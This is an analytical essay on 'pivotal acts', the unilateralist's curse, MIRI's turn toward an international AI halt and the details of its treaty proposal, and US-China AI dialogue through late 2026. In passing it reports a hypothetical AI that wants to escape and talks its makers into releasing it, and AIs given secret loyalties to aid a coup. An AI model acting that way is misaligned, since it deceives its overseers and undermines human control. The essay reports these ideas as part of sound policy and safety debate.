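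He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. Early in the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the use of some tests. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make a disaster more likely overall. Bensinger expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra partners and committees, which he worried would make them too slow to matter.

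An opponent in the discussion replied that on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the stigma instead falls on gentler proposals, which many readers dismiss as unworkable while taking pivotal acts for granted. This commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave about the same figure for a pivotal process, assuming that anything saves the future. He suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously.

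Critch's and Bensinger's warnings are easier to reconcile than they seem in the exchange. The harms Critch describes come mostly from an AGI company recruiting and preparing for an attack, and researchers elsewhere can study pivotal acts without doing either. But the warnings conflict again if those researchers conclude that a company must act, because the company would then have to prepare, and its rivals could read the same research.

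### Would an aligned AGI correct its makers?

Another commenter thought the makers' intentions hardly mattered. If their AGI were an aligned Sovereign, it would act alone or through many institutions, whichever was best. If it took orders, its makers would ask it what to do, and it would talk them out of a bad plan. Rivals could foresee this, so they would have no reason to care what the makers had intended beforehand.

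This skips the period Critch is most worried about, before anyone has an AGI to consult, when the hiring, the distrust and the race all happen. It also assumes that the makers know their AGI is aligned. A commenter on Critch's first post pointed out that an AI that wanted to escape might well tell its makers to release it so that it could stop all the reckless companies.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that an AI able to argue about world strategy in English would already be too capable to be safe, unless its makers had first solved alignment for more limited systems. If that is right, the first AGI to perform a pivotal act shouldn't give strategic advice. Its makers would have to rely on their own judgement, and their attitude beforehand would matter a great deal.

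The first commenter conceded that a pivotal process might come early enough to keep anyone from building an autonomous AGI until people had solved alignment, but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment had a much better chance.

### Alexander's question and the unilateralist's curse

The writer Scott Alexander accepted that founding a "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company" might be a bad idea, but he thought a team that found itself able to stop every other project should perhaps do it. If a team had reached that point, he reasoned, rivals were probably close behind and regulation had failed to prevent the situation. He suggested a norm that good people who stumble into this position should act. He didn't expect the norm to make the race worse, because bad people would seize power anyway and good people should be equally happy for another good person to act.

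Alexander's norm avoids the hiring problem, since no company has to recruit for an attack, but it does less to reduce the laboratories' fear of each other. If every well-meaning laboratory has promised to shut down the others when it can, each still has a reason to gain that ability first, unless it trusts the others' goodwill and competence as much as its own.

His main worry was that a team might act without being sure its own AI was aligned. He thought the team could handle this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the danger of acting now with the danger of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in making that comparison.

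Critch's account suggests that the judgement can go wrong because people who have spent years preparing for an act will want to perform it. But it can also go wrong when no team is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, illustrated this with a dangerous technology. Four people out of five may decide against releasing it, but the fifth can release it anyway.

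The effect resembles the winner's curse at auctions, which is the starting point of Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). The bidder who values the item most wins, and so may well pay too much. Similarly, the team that performs a pivotal act is likely to be the one with the most favourable view of its own AI.

Suppose five groups could each perform a pivotal act that would be a disaster. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With ten groups it is about 65%. To bring the overall risk for five groups down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

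The same calculation applies when the act is safe and necessary. If each group has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it goes ahead depends on how many groups have to agree.

| Groups that must approve | Chance that a disastrous act goes ahead | Chance that nobody performs a necessary act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
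| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every group a veto therefore creates the opposite problem, while a majority vote does well in both cases. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage agents from acting alone, and consider three ways to put it into practice. But as a critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out, they concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Freitas-Groff also suggests that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the curse. That instinct would help little in Critch's case, because the project has selected people for being willing to defy everyone else.

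The 41% figure falls if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all five rely on the same faulty safety test, they are all wrong together, and the chance that someone acts is only 10%. If half of each group's 10% risk comes from a shared mistake and the rest is independent, the chance is about 28%. But shared mistakes also make voting less useful, because groups that trust the same faulty test will all approve the same disastrous act. They would need a judge who tests the AI in some other way.

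Wentworth defended unilateral action by imagining a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. He said that anyone who had it should obviously release it, because official approval would take a decade or more. His argument depends heavily on the stipulation that the virus works as described. A real team would only believe that it did, and the curse applies to that belief.

The case for acting is stronger if waiting is also deadly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which several groups have AGIs that obey orders, and vicious people attack first while better ones hope for peace. It concludes that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs capable of fully improving themselves spread.

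A group that correctly estimates the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it acts and 50% if it waits should act. But the first group to act probably underestimates the danger of its own AI or overestimates the danger of waiting, so a group should distrust a small gap between its two estimates. If waiting means almost certain death, as Yudkowsky believes, even a large correction for these errors won't change the decision. As AGI spreads, waiting becomes more dangerous, but more groups could also wrongly decide to act.

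## Who may act for everyone, and MIRI's turn to an international halt

A commenter on Critch's first post asked what a group that destroyed every GPU in the world was meant to do next. The commenter argued that every state would treat the group as an enemy, crush it, rebuild the chip factories, and resume the race with more hostility. To survive, the group would need an AI that could defeat every army on Earth. To keep society from falling apart afterwards, it would have to govern, or make existing governments follow its plans.

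Another participant agreed that melting the chips wouldn't be a pivotal act unless the group also stopped anyone from making new ones. It might do this with AI-written propaganda, or with nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate and do little except destroy GPUs. The first commenter replied that persuasion on this scale is just another way of ruling the world, and that engineers would find chip designs the nanomachines didn't recognise. The commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into something close to a world government. Bostrom calls such an agency a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level with no effective rival.

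This is a serious problem for the Task AGI, because an AI that can hold off armies and help run the world isn't very limited. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of MIRI's strategy, also expects the race to restart the day after someone burns all the GPUs (*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, 2025). He writes as though he knows which act Yudkowsky really had in mind, and thinks it has similar problems, but he doesn't name it either.

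Some pivotal acts would be gentler. One defender of the idea usually imagined uploaded minds working out how to build a CEV system, so that nobody would have to use force unless someone else was about to destroy the world. This works only if the developers have a long enough lead and the finished system can honestly persuade everyone else not to build a dangerous AI.

### Power that nobody else can check

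In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to the amount of power that many of Yudkowsky's examples give one laboratory. The laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition, including that of states, and uses it for something fairly modest, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let it dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond.

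The laboratory could promise to deal only with the chips, but a government has to plan for what the laboratory could do as well as what it intends, because intentions are hard to prove and may change once nobody can resist the laboratory.

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, addressed this worry in October 2022. He agreed that a small group must not decide how the future goes, and that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since no such collaboration existed, he thought preventing the catastrophe would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He said that group should end the immediate danger and then pass the long-term choices to a process that leaves room for moral growth. In his view, it shouldn't lock in its own values or those of any present society, just as people today wouldn't want to live forever under the morals of ancient Rome.

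Soares gave several reasons to expect the group to behave well. He thought anyone who could align an AGI well enough to end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would be more willing to give up control. He also said the serious alignment researchers he knew already took it for granted that nobody should become dictator for life.

These are all reasons to trust the group, but none of them can force it to hand over power. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, no court or army can either. The 2004 CEV plan at least shut the programmers out after launch, whereas the operators of a Task AGI would have a respectable reason to keep control, since someone must prevent new AGI projects until the handover is complete.

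Soares doesn't say who would judge whether the handover had happened. He rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future as unrealistic, so the group would presumably choose a different process. Different rules for who takes part and how large a majority they need could lead to very different futures. The group could give outsiders a veto before it acts, but then it would have to tell them about the plan and would no longer be acting alone.

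### Was the plan a mistake from the start?

MIRI's defenders can say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying to build a safe AI in case the problem was easy. Wei Dai, who had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004, thinks it was a bad plan even on what people knew at the time. He is mainly criticising the plan of around 2013 to build a Sovereign, and gives five reasons:

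1. MIRI was relying on its own controversial theory of what morality is.
2. A small team couldn't expect to find every hidden safety problem. If it was careful enough to see this, it would never launch the AI, and the project was pointless. If it launched anyway, it was reckless.
3. A successful project would have put a small group in control of the world's fate.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
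5. The plan inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drowned out people who wanted to slow it down.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was partly playing devil's advocate, answered that the fifth point confuses Yudkowsky's attempt to build a safe AI with his efforts to tell everyone how important superintelligence would be. Byrnes thought the publicity might have sped up the race, but doubted that the founders of DeepMind were trying to beat MIRI, which they probably expected to fail. He considered the other four problems real but unavoidable, because a large international project would also have to rely on disputed philosophy, and would miss hidden flaws and leave a few people holding enormous power.

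Byrnes's most important reply is that MIRI had never presented the plan as good, only as better than the alternatives, so a list of its faults can't refute it. Wei Dai's alternative was to raise human intelligence first, for instance through embryo selection, and try to delay AI in the meantime. Byrnes expected this to speed up all research, including dangerous research, because most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety.

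The argument about hidden flaws is stronger than the others. Wei Dai compares the project to cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system was secure, invited the whole field to attack them, and still discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. A small team working quickly and in secret would be much less likely to catch its mistakes. Another commenter replied that experts can sometimes build systems that are probably secure, and that a pivotal act might be right in desperate circumstances if the solution had survived comprehensive scrutiny. Wei Dai could accept something like this if the scrutiny meant thousands of first-rate researchers working for years or decades. But a project with that many reviewers could hardly stay secret, and to finish, it would need a long pause in the AI race.

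Participants in the thread also disagreed about what MIRI had planned. One saw a huge difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds AGI to use it for a pivotal act, and thought MIRI had mostly done the second. A former insider recalled suggesting that AI could be used to earn billions of dollars and being told the act had to be much bigger, but thought it unclear how far MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself. Wei Dai's post had accused MIRI of planning an AI that would take over the world, and he changed this to a "world-altering" AI.

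### Rivals and coups

Later work gives governments more specific reasons to fear a unilateral bid for power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the argument is right, a group preparing a pivotal act would probably be stopped before performing it, unless it could hide the preparations. But the standoff depends on rivals noticing the danger in time, and it could start a war if they misread what they see.

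Tom Davidson and colleagues studied a similar danger inside countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AIs that replace them may not refuse. The danger grows if AIs are loyal to one leader, if someone builds secret loyalties into them, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable systems. A laboratory planning a pivotal act would need that sole access, whatever its motives, and any employee with enough control of the AI could use it to seize power.

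### Why MIRI changed course

In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main goal. MIRI said in a strategy update early the next year that it had previously seen more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, after its own research push of 2017 to 2020 largely failed, and because it found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than it had expected. Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

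MIRI still thought the new policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed. She didn't expect much regulatory success within one to three years, and thought MIRI would do more good by giving regulators and laboratories stronger technical evidence.

The commenter who had favoured uploading human minds moved the same way, writing in a later discussion that AI-enabled pivotal acts were no longer the best path. They now favoured international bans and human enhancement, because alignment looked too hard for people to rely on an aligned AI at all. This reason differs from Critch's and Christiano's. MIRI's change of course was not based on a belief that a unilateral act would be illegitimate, so a breakthrough in alignment could revive the old argument.

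A halt that lasted long enough would be a pivotal act in Arbital's broad sense, and a participant in Wei Dai's thread described MIRI's current work in those terms. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours this scenario, in which the off switch leads to a coordinated halt.

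### What the treaty would require

MIRI's governance team has made the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left others free to continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that stops development everywhere, possibly for decades.

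The agreement limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It measures hardware against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and an international body monitors it |
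| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The hardware limit therefore works well against the largest secret runs, but the coalition would need informants or inspections to catch many of the smaller ones.

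Limits on computing aren't enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the run that took two years would take about 27 days after three years of progress. The agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Enforcing the ban may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but ideas are easier to hide than data centres.

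A treaty addresses rebuilding more effectively than an attack on GPUs does, because the governments that could rebuild the chip industry would be the ones controlling it. The industry also has few suppliers. MIRI notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The coalition would track new chips from these factories and use intelligence agencies to find existing ones.

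If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, take military action. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to help dismantle its ability to build superintelligence. The other members could still act against it afterwards.

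### Is a halt still unilateral?

A country that never signed the agreement would have good reason to object that the coalition was acting against it without its consent. The coalition would deny it AI chips, ban imports of its AI services and sabotage its forbidden research. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance of former rivals. That may be a fair description, but a country that doesn't believe in the danger would see two superpowers forcing it to give up a valuable technology.

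The halt differs from a laboratory's pivotal act in three important ways. The rules would be public, so a country would know what would provoke an attack and could avoid doing it. The United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. Nobody would need to build a powerful AGI to enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues argue that without a halt, one to ten people might control superintelligence. Critics had made much the same complaint about MIRI's earlier plan.

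The drafts differ in how much say they give other countries. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, countries elect the other ten members, and most decisions need a simple majority. In the governance team's agreement, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree on decisions. It may admit other countries, but MIRI acknowledges that it might never do so. The team prefers a small council because it can change the rules quickly.

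The smaller council makes the halt easier to run but harder to defend as an act on everyone's behalf. The council reviews whether military actions were necessary and proportionate, and if those reviews also require unanimity, either superpower could block a finding against itself. The council would presumably also decide when the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as an alignment field with years of proven success, but leave the details open. They therefore don't settle who decides when to hand power back, which Soares also left unanswered. Unlike a single laboratory, two rival governments can at least restrain each other, although both might like to keep everyone else out.

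Enforcement might also fail. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world deals with a country that seeks dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and in MIRI's view even one such failure would be too many for a halt on AI. Enforcing a halt might be easier because advanced AI chips are harder to make than nuclear weapons, so long as the supply chain stays narrow.

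### What governments had done by December 2026

When their proposed agreement appeared in conference proceedings that July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue two months later, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

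After Trump and Xi met that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that China's statement uses the term "AI". The name therefore doesn't mean that the dialogue concerns superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

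MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty in stages includes secure channels between senior officials, so the incident channel is a small step along that path. But at the same stage MIRI wants each country to warn the other before major training runs, and at an earlier stage it wants each to track its own AI chips. The September announcement committed the two countries only to exchange views and report incidents.

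On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but hadn't gone into what it meant. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Under MIRI's agreement, both countries would apply such controls to outsiders, but the United States is applying them to China, whose cooperation the agreement would need. The US controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would make it harder to keep track of the world's chips.
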